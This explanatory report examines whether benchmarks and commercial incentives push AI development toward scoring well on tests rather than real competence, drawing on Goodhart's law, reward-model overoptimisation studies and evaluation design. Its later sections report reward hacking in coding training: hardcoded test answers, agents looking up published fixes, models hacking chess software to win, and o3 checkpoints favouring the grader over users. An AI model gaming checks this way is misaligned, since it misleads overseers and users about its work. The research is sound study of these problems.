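# Do commercial incentives, benchmarks and safety frameworks select for AI systems that optimise evaluations rather than understanding?

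## The claim and what would count as evidence

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers judge them mostly by tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. "Evaluation" is a broader term for any test of a model's ability or conduct, including expert review and the safety tests that developers run before a release.

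Critics argue that this reliance on tests distorts what companies build. They say that training, marketing and safety policy all favour models that do well on tests, and that a model can do well on a test without having the competence it is meant to measure. Defenders reply that much of the field's progress is due to benchmarks. The dispute depends partly on how developers make and choose models, which involves more scoring than an outsider might expect.

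### How developers build, choose and sell a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. A model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The training program scores the model by its prediction error and adjusts those strengths to reduce it, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months.

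Reinforcement learning comes later. The model tries a task, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the attempt. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, explained the basic method in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). A model may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before it proposes a solution. The grader scores the solution, and the training program uses that one score as the signal for every step that led to it. Habits that tend to produce high scores therefore become more frequent, whether or not the task's designer wanted them.

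Developers try several mixtures of data, repeat training stages with different settings and save copies, or checkpoints, along the way, then choose among the results. Most companies disclose little about how they choose. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and checkpoints behind a family of models. The team built a suite of benchmarks to compare training recipes and tested the recipes on small models to save money. Small models often score no better than chance on hard tasks, so the team grouped similar tasks, devised substitute measures on which small models do differ, and dropped some tasks whose results were too noisy. An ability that small models do not show has no influence on the recipe at this point unless someone finds a substitute measure for it. Later the team ran one stage of training for its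 larger model twice in parallel, merged the results and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoints.

Other developers have made such choices routine. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that stops training once test results have fallen several times in a row and keeps the best earlier checkpoint rather than the newest one.

After a model is released, buyers use its benchmark scores as a guide, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that this makes benchmarks an important marketing tool. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that chief executives now quote their company's MMLU score to shareholders. MMLU is a benchmark of about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions.

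Safety tests, by contrast, give developers a reason to want a low score, because a high one can lead to them having to add safeguards. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices to develop weapons.

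All of these are cases of selection, meaning any process that keeps or strengthens some variants because they score well. The variants may be behaviours of a model in training, versions of a model, or rival products.

### The argument in premises

The critics' case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Investors, customers, publishers and regulators reward developers for results that somebody can measure.
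2. The available measures miss part of what matters.
3. When rewards depend on a measure, developers shift their effort towards what it captures.
4. So AI systems come to be better at tests than at the work the tests stand for.

Evidence could count against the claim in each line, though some claims are safer than others. It is hard to dispute that good scores are rewarded. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Researchers also have an incentive to score well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) repeats Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the expectation that a new method should beat the best existing score. There are opposing incentives too, since customers can stop paying for a product they find useless, whatever its score.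 How strong these are remains an open question.

Measures miss something almost by definition, because no finite list of tasks can cover everything people want from a general-purpose system. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a children's story in which a Muppet tours a museum of "everything in the whole wide world" and finds a last door, labelled "Everything Else", that opens onto the street. The empirical question is what the tests leave out, and whether they all leave out the same things. If the gaps fell at random, adding more benchmarks would gradually fill them.

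*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates companies competing on benchmarks that don't match their customers' needs. Each company has six kinds of ability, including reasoning, coding, communication and safety. Over 40 rounds, the companies face a growing suite of benchmarks, 13 in all, which together give reasoning and coding more weight than the simulated customers do. Companies that follow the scores therefore invest in a different mix of abilities from the one customers need. The researchers built this mismatch into the model, basing it on the benchmarks of 2023, so the simulation can show what would happen if benchmarks shared such a gap, but not how large the real gap is. Interviews with 19 policy analysts, academics and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions provide more direct evidence, though the sample is small. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) reports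 that most of them doubted the relevance of the scores to real tasks.

Outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside companies, so it is hard for them to tell whether developers do shift their effort. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams producing new tasks for reinforcement learning. He thinks those teams take inspiration from the evaluations, often inadvertently, because everyone wants the model to look good on release day. He presented this as a possible explanation of what he observes and gave no data, but his view is notable because he helped to build the field. *The Benchmark Trap* notes that training on examples that closely resemble the test has effects similar to memorising it, so what Sutskever describes would not require any test questions to leak.

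The conclusion follows from the three premises only if we also assume that training aimed at tests does not fully carry over to other work. If practice on benchmark-like tasks improved everything else by the same amount, the shift of effort would do no harm. Most of the disagreement is about this assumption, and the evidence on it is mixed.

The team behind an earlier Allen Institute model set aside a group of tests that played no part in its development decisions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on the development benchmarks largely carried over to these held-out tests. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, had models make eight attempts at each task. Each attempt received a development score, which the model could consult, and a hidden score on other cases. Picking the attempt with the best development score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a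 random pick, about half the gain from always picking the attempt with the best hidden score. In both studies, selection by score found real quality but missed some. Both measured transfer between tests, however, which is a shorter step than transfer from a test to a job.

On the other side, Fodor cites a study in which training several models on practice material for question-answering benchmarks doubled their performance, while training on some benchmarks lowered results on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" for the tendency of systems to do better in pre-release tests than in real conditions. The report's evidence ends in December 2025, and the field changes quickly.

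The conclusion is also a relative one, which would hold even if models improved at both tests and work every year, as long as their test scores rose faster. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still expect AI systems to become very capable.

### A testable sense of "understanding"

Critics often say that a model has the right answers but does not understand the subject. No benchmark will settle whether machines have minds, so this report defines understanding by what a model can do. A model understands a subject to the extent that it can solve new problems, still answers correctly when questions are reworded, applies the same concept consistently across different uses, and expresses confidence that reflects how likely it is to be right. Researchers can test for these abilities by writing problems after a model's training has ended, rewording questions, looking for contradictions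 between its answers, and comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right. A model can pass some of these checks and fail others, so its understanding is a matter of degree and may vary by subject.

In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) defend testing models under varied conditions. A model may reach a correct answer by robust reasoning, by completing a memorised pattern or by coincidence, and a single accuracy figure does not show which. Experimenters can tell these apart by varying the conditions, without taking any view on consciousness.

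Fodor collects several definite results from such checks on models from 2023 and 2024. In one study, ChatGPT changed its answers 20 to 40 percent of the time when researchers slightly reworded questions about facts and sentence meanings. In another, GPT-4 scored nearly 100 percent on some of the five forms of a puzzle about other people's false beliefs, and zero on two others. Those models are obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show what a failure of understanding looks like in data.

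A philosopher who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience will object that this definition captures only its outward signs. That may be right, but a hospital or software company that buys a model depends on those signs. Even people with firm views on whether machines can understand end up arguing about test validity. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, because human intelligence arises from a kind of complex system that no mathematical model can adequately capture. Yet they rely on audits of the tests when they discuss benchmark scores, and someone who rejects their impossibility thesis can weigh the same audits.

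### Three things a high score can mean

Arguments about benchmarks often run together three different situations.

A model can score highly on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image-recognition model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy but had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20 percent. That drop understates the problem, because a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed. A model can also score highly by memorising answers. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later.

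A score can also reflect an ability that is real but narrow. Sutskever illustrated this to Patel with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both can solve contest problems, and a new contest would confirm it. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career and thinks current models resemble the first. His comparison is an intuition about people and does not establish how narrow any particular model is.

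Alternatively, the model may have a real, broad ability that the benchmark happens to measure. A developer who improves a model's general reasoning will raise its mathematics score along with much else. That would produce the kind of carry-over reported in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*.

New questions of the same type will expose a false score, but a model with a narrow ability will answer them easily. Only tasks of a different type, or results from actual work, can show whether the ability is narrow or broad. A model whose training data included a leaked benchmark may still have the ability the benchmark tests, and a good result on a leak-free version does not prove that the ability extends any further.

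### Who holds what

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and identified nine kinds of problem with benchmarks. They blame much of this on misaligned incentives, because companies use benchmarks to attract customers and investors, which discourages them from examining their own models' weaknesses. The review included only works whose main purpose was to point out faults in benchmarking, so although it is a good guide to possible problems, it is poor evidence of how common they are.

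James Fodor, of the University of Melbourne, makes the stronger claim that benchmark scores are not a reliable indicator of general cognitive ability. He also cautions that a problem that requires deep insight from a human may not require it from a machine, which might reach the answer by a shallower route.

The Stanford statistician David Donoho gives the most ambitious defence of shared tests in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He credits the rapid progress of machine learning to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun immediately, and competing on a common task with a public ranking. Together they let a researcher reproduce a rival's result within minutes, modify it and see at once whether the change helped. But Donoho does not think competition is enough. He warns that without shared code, a winning method may be a set of random tweaks that came first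 by luck, and he says that review by other researchers is what turns results into lasting knowledge. Companies that publish scores but keep their methods secret have adopted only part of what he recommends, so his defence does not fully cover them.

In his Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt lists the standard complaints about benchmarks and writes, "All of this is true." He still thinks benchmarks worked, which he attributes to model rankings carrying over to other datasets even when scores do not. In the 2010s, the models that did best on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, also tended to do best on other image datasets, although their accuracy varied from one to the next. The ranking held even on ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

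Hardt does not claim the same stability for language models. They train on much of the internet, so a worse model may rank higher because it had more practice on similar questions, and people are running out of ways to grade models that surpass them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) goes further and treats a benchmark's validity as a resource that gets used up. Hardt is more hopeful. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his position as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". One fix he proposes is to train every model on the same task-specific data just before the test, so that all are equally prepared. This would make the ranking fairer, but it would not show a buyer whether the top model is good enough for the job, which is the question behind most of the critics' complaints.

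## Why choosing by a score favours what the score misses

A buyer who picks the top-ranked model usually gets one that is less able than its score suggests, even if nobody has cheated and every question is sound. The effect is statistical, and a small example shows how large it can be.

### The best of 25

Suppose a developer wants the most able of 25 versions of a model. It cannot observe ability directly, so it gives all 25 the same test. Each version's score S is the sum of its ability C and its test-specific skill E, meaning whatever helps on this test and nowhere else, such as familiarity with the question format. Suppose also that C and E are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

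The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 25 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.8. Ability and test-specific skill vary equally, so each contributes half of that, and the winner's ability is about 1.4. A developer who could see ability directly would have picked a system with an ability of 1.97 on average.

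If familiarity with the format matters more, so that E has a standard deviation of 2, the winner scores about 4.4. Ability accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores, so the winner's ability is about 0.9. The winning score has risen by more than half, but the winner's ability has fallen by more than a third. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the general rule that, for bell curves centred on zero, the expected ability behind a score is the score multiplied by Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(E)).

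Choosing by score still helps, since the winner's ability of 0.9 is well above the average of 0, and adding candidates always raises it. But with the worse test, the developer would need more than 600 versions to find a winner as able as the one they would find among 25 with the better test. Companies that privately try many versions on a public ranking are selecting this way, and each extra version widens the gap between the winner's score and its ability.

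### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The better-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them.

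The best-of-25 example illustrates *regressional* Goodhart. The proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so choosing the highest score partly selects for options whose score overstates how well they meet the goal. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to handle, because anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount the score accordingly.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates beyond the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated. Gao and colleagues give the example of a grader that has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

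Answer length also illustrates *causal* Goodhart, in which the proxy and the goal share a cause but changing one does not change the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent, such as a developer or the model itself, games the proxy. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the datasets in a benchmark suite as voters and the models as candidates, and calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on for its model to win. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which reasoning models, told to beat a strong chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win.

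These differences matter for the critics' case because noise in the bell-curve example makes selection less efficient but never harmful, whereas the other three mechanisms can make further selection useless or damaging.

### Do test skill and understanding compete?

So far the set of candidates has been fixed, but in practice developers also decide what to work on. Economists have a standard model of that decision, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. In it, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A teacher, for instance, can prepare pupils for an exam or encourage their curiosity, but the school sees only the exam results. The model can be used to work out how a larger bonus for those results would affect pupils' curiosity.

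Whether choosing by a score favours what the score misses depends on how work on the scored task affects work on the unscored one. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and as complements if it makes further effort easier.

A simple version of the model shows why this matters. Let *a* be effort on the measured task and *b* effort on the unmeasured one, and let the total cost of effort be a²/2 + b²/2 + kab, with k between −1 and 1. The employer pays *p* for each unit of *a*. The agent also has some reason of its own, worth *w* per unit, to work on *b*. For a teacher this might be professional pride, and for an AI developer it might be customers who leave when a product disappoints. The agent does best by choosing

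b = (w − kp) / (1 − k²).

If k is positive, the tasks compete, so a higher reward *p* draws effort away from the unmeasured task. With w = 1 and k = 0.5, doubling the reward from 1 to 2 cuts *b* from 0.67 to zero. If k is −0.5, the tasks support each other, and the same increase raises *b* from 2 to 2.67.

Much of the dispute over benchmarks is about the sign of k in AI training. Practice on one test's question format takes computing time and researchers' attention that could have gone elsewhere, which suggests competition. But a model that learns to check its own reasoning should improve both on the test and in other work.

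The same question affects selection. The table repeats the best-of-25 calculation with test-specific skill and ability correlated across the candidates.

| Standard deviation of test-specific skill | Its correlation with ability | Winner's score | Winner's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 2.8 | −0.7 |

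In the last row, choosing by score picks a model that is worse than average. Its winning score is the same as in the first row, so nobody could distinguish the two situations by looking at the winner's score.

Comparing companies will not reveal the sign of k either. A company with more computing power can do more test preparation and more general training, so the two may rise together across the industry even if every company has to do less of one to do more of the other. To find the sign, researchers would have to hold the budget fixed and vary how a developer spends it.

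In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the Holmström–Milgrom model to an AI system. They assume that the system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities and that its graders check only some of them. They prove that the system will then put too little effort into the unchecked qualities, whatever the training method. They also argue that the problem grows as systems get more tools, because the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while budgets for checking them usually grow more slowly.

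The proof relies heavily on the fixed budget, which makes effort spent on one quality unavailable for another. Wang and Huang concede that if reasoning effort improves accuracy and coherence together, an unchecked quality can benefit from work on a checked one, but they maintain that some shortfall remains as long as the overlap is imperfect. Their result compares the system with an ideal allocation of the same budget. It does not imply that unchecked qualities get worse over time, because a growing budget can raise all of them.

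Evidence from real models is mixed. The Allen Institute's models improved on held-out tests as well as on its development benchmarks, as they would if the abilities were complements. In the study that Fodor cites, training on some benchmarks lowered results on others, which looks more like competition. Whether abilities complement each other or compete may well depend on the kind of training.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

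In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when a model is trained heavily against an imperfect grader. Developers often train chat models against a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgments were too expensive to collect throughout the experiment, so the team used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

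They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. For the best-of-*n* method, the gold score R followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from those the original model would give, and α and β are constants for each proxy. At first the gain αd dominates. The loss βd² grows faster, and the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning the formula was R = d(α − β log d). The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

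Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise true quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimisation led to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak in true quality. A penalty for moving too far from the original model only had the same effect as stopping optimisation earlier.

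The models in that experiment are obsolete, but later work has found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew slowly, in line with √(log M). If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40 percent. Their theory also implies that the amount of optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, and that increasing it faster risks passing the peak. They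 compare the process to choosing among random draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, which is close to the best-of-25 problem.

A limitation of all these experiments is that the researchers needed a gold score, or a substitute for one, to compare with the proxy and see the peak. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

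### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know beforehand whether further optimisation will help or harm. The objective a developer writes down never fully captures what the developer wants, and training never fully achieves that objective because data, model size and computing time are limited. The effect of further optimisation depends on how common extreme errors in the written objective are, compared with extreme values of the true goal. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can work out that comparison in advance. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, because continuing it could eventually produce systems that people can no longer control.

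*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve, choosing too strictly can do harm. By the paper's rough calculation for the heavy-tailed case, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for selecting at least about the top half of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent.

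The argument therefore holds only if errors in AI training are heavy-tailed, which nobody has established. Maier and colleagues call harmful over-optimisation a "plausible default" because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions the measure ignores. That reasoning gives reason for concern without measuring the errors. Benchmark scores also have a ceiling, so results about unlimited errors do not apply to them directly. A similar problem can still occur near the ceiling. If 3 percent of a test's official answers are wrong, only a model that gives those wrong answers can score 100 percent.

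The argument also relies on tail thickness as the main factor deciding whether optimisation helps or harms, and later work complicates this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. With bell curves, they find that the goal keeps rising with the measure if the goal varies more than the error. That condition excludes the last two rows of the table above, where test-specific skill varies more than ability and competes with it. They then construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors go with low values of the goal. Optimisation drives the goal to its minimum in this example, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. How the error relates to the goal can therefore matter as much as how large the error gets, which again raises the question of whether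 test skill and ability compete. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

Even if nobody can calculate the breaking point beforehand, a developer may be able to notice it in time. The developer can collect fresh human judgments or run held-out tests during training, and return to an earlier checkpoint if the results get worse. Maier and colleagues are worried about loss of control, which they consider irreversible, so noticing late would not help. The argument is weaker for ordinary over-optimisation of test scores, because a developer can undo the damage. But the checks are also proxies, and they become less reliable if the developer keeps using them to choose models.

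### Designing tests for developers who respond to them

If developers will train for whatever a test rewards, a benchmark designer can try to choose a test for which the developers' best strategy is to improve their models generally. Two groups at Stanford worked on this in 2026.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and the developer then builds the model it expects to score best. Neither knows every task that matters to society. The paper proves that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome, because there may always be an important task outside the set that the developer has no reason to work on. This can happen without leaked questions, since the developer can improve honestly on every published task and still neglect the rest.

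Their remedy is for the evaluator to draw a task at random from a private pool. The developer then does best by preparing for everything it thinks the evaluator might ask. The resulting loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and what society needs, where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. If the developer overestimates what is in the pool, the evaluator can encourage work on tasks it has never thought of. But a developer that expects a narrow pool will train for a narrow set of tasks.

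Secrecy also protects the test less over time, because the developer learns from every task it sees. A single task gives a very noisy score, so the evaluator will want to use *k* tasks in each round. After *t* rounds, the upper limit on the loss is 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and 40 on each test, this limit reaches half of its maximum after ten rounds. To counter this, the evaluator has to keep finding gaps in the test, for example from users' reports of failures, and adding tasks that fill them.

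Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The simulated tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator knew only tasks that used four of them. The loss to society kept growing over the rounds without corrections, but peaked and then declined with them. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating the pool, which they say is how many benchmarks work by default. But the simulated developer has a fixed capacity to divide among skills, so improving one weakens another. If skills support each other in real training, a narrow public test would do less damage. Another drawback of private tests is that outsiders cannot easily audit them.

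Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, keep the test public and ask how much each question should count. Benchmarks usually weight every question equally. In the simplest version of their model, which adapts Holmström and Milgrom's, the best weight for a question is

v = w × x/(x + rs),

where *w* is its value to society, *x* is how cheaply a lab can improve on it, *s* is how much results vary by chance, and *r* is the lab's aversion to risk. Questions with noisy results get less weight because a cautious lab will not invest much in a gain that may fail to show up.

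The group then estimated these quantities for a set of common benchmarks, including MMLU. Fine-tuning, or further training on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve on about half the questions. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for about a third, and extra pretraining for 14 percent. Questions in the pretraining group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those in the fine-tuning group. Weighting all questions equally therefore encourages labs to work on whatever fine-tuning can fix. The cost estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and may not hold for larger models.

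The ranking of questions also depends on whose values count. Haupt and colleagues used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. By that standard, every mathematics question did worse than at least one general-knowledge question. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that consumers, scientists and others might value different things.

Haupt and colleagues' basic model has a single lab. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) considers several developers that can each improve different abilities at low cost, and examines whether a shared leaderboard makes their models more alike or more specialised. In the full version of Haupt and colleagues' model, *x* becomes a matrix that records how far the same training activity improves performance on several questions at once. This matrix would show directly which tested abilities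 support each other, but the group estimated a separate cost of improvement for each question and did not recover the matrix.

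## Training against automatic graders

Most selection by score happens during training, long before a customer sees the model. Reinforcement learning is the training stage that strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores well. It suits programming because a computer can run the code and check the result automatically. Programming is also where researchers have most often found reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

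### One bug, eight attempts

Suppose a calendar program gives February the wrong number of days in some years. The training task consists of the faulty program, a description of the bug and some unit tests, which are short programs that run the code on particular inputs and compare the output with the right answer. These tests check the years 1900, 2023 and 2024. The model makes eight separate attempts, in each of which it may read files, edit code and try it out. The grader then runs the tests and scores each attempt 1 if it passes all of them and 0 if it doesn't.

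In a common version of the method, the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the eight attempts pass, each success gets a weight of +1 and each failure −1. If only one passes, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The program then adjusts the model to make the steps in positively weighted attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

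Three different attempts could pass these tests. One applies the full rule for leap years. Another is an honest fix with a mistake, since it leaves out the exception that makes 2000 a leap year although 1900 was not. A third just contains the right answers for 1900, 2023 and 2024. Only the first fixes the program, but the grader gives all three the same score, so training strengthens them equally. A test for the year 2000 would catch the second attempt, and a test on randomly chosen years would probably catch the third. Graders also sometimes reject correct code because the tests are flawed.

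The weighting makes hacks most dangerous on tasks that are too hard for the model. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast code for graphics chips. When a small model could not produce correct code, its hacked attempts were probably the only ones to earn any reward, so training strengthened them disproportionately. The team switched to a more capable model, which still sometimes hacked by improving only the trivial parts of a program. Stricter checks then gave such attempts a score of zero. Developers can't avoid the problem by keeping to easy tasks, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves.

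*hacktrace* (2026) shows how far the two goals can diverge by comparing results on the tests a model could see with results on the full set. In seven of ten training runs without the paper's countermeasure, the final model passed the visible tests on at least 90 percent of problems but the full set on only about 2 percent. Two other runs collapsed and solved nothing. The model from the remaining run did not game the tests, but it passed the visible ones on only 8 percent of problems, so anyone choosing among the ten by visible score would have discarded it.

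Learning to hack a grader can also keep a model from learning the intended skill. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small Alibaba models in an environment that allowed hacking, with and without a correction to the training signal. For the smaller model, the correction cut the hacking rate from 79 to 18 percent and raised the score on LeetCode programming problems from 11.5 to 20.1. The larger model improved by a similar proportion. In terms of the effort model described earlier, hacking and programming skill were substitutes here. The environment made cheating unusually easy, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial training.

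### Where the tasks come from

Reinforcement learning uses up tasks quickly, because a task stops being useful once the model solves it every time. Each new task has to be built into an environment, which also includes a grader and the software the model works in. Environments take a lot of work to build and check, so some developers buy them from suppliers as well as making their own. If a buyer judges an environment by whether it raises benchmark scores, suppliers have a reason to imitate the benchmarks.

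The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Alibaba's Qwen team built training tasks for its coding model. The team compares the model with rivals on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, with tests that a fix has to pass. For training, the team also collected bug fixes from GitHub and divided each into a faulty program, a fix and a set of tests. It then planted new bugs in existing programs to produce about 800,000 more tasks. The model therefore practised on tasks with almost the same form as those in SWE-bench Verified. This is not contamination, because the team removed tasks that overlapped with its benchmarks.

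Professional programmers also spend much of their time fixing bugs, so that resemblance is not a fault in itself. How much of the improvement carries over matters more, and the Qwen team's results on this are mixed. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained its model on records of agents at work. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software called a scaffold to read files and run commands. More of this training steadily raised scores within the same scaffold but helped much less in others, so part of the gain came from familiarity with the scaffold. The team also measured how well various models followed the command formats of five coding tools. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 100 percent with one tool and zero with another.

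The finished coding model scored 83 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70 percent for a general-purpose model built on the same pretrained base. Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, barely changed. The team concludes that reasoning learned from code can transfer to mathematics. But the coding model had also gone through a great deal of other extra training, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement.

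During that reinforcement learning, the agents started looking up published bug fixes instead of working out their own. The team had already closed the known routes to the answers, but the agents found others as they became more capable. Cutting off the internet was not practical, because agents need it for legitimate tasks such as installing software. The team therefore wrote a rule that blocks suspicious commands and tells the agent that the action is prohibited.

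It compared training with and without this block. Without it, agents learned new ways of retrieving the answers. The team inspected transcripts from training with the block by hand and found almost no hacking. These agents also learned to work on a problem for longer, going from about 50 turns per task to 130. A fairly small change to the environment thus determined whether training rewarded debugging or looking up answers. However, the block targets only one type of command, so it doesn't prevent other kinds of hacks.

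### Whose approval the model follows

A model might learn a few tricks for particular tests, or it might learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. It is difficult to tell which it has learned. A model that aims to score well with the grader and one that aims to help the user will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model sides with its grader or its users by changing what it believed each preferred. The team, from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a fictional world. In one version of that world, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double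 ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The team trained one copy of a model on each version and then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy used the marks its own grader supposedly preferred, the model was siding with the grader.

The design requires the grader's preferences to conflict with the user's. If the documents had described only the grader's preferences, a helpful model might reasonably have treated them as the user's too. The documents also never showed a model acting on anyone's preferences, so there was no such behaviour to imitate.

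The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the product that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed little during training. They should have changed too if later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

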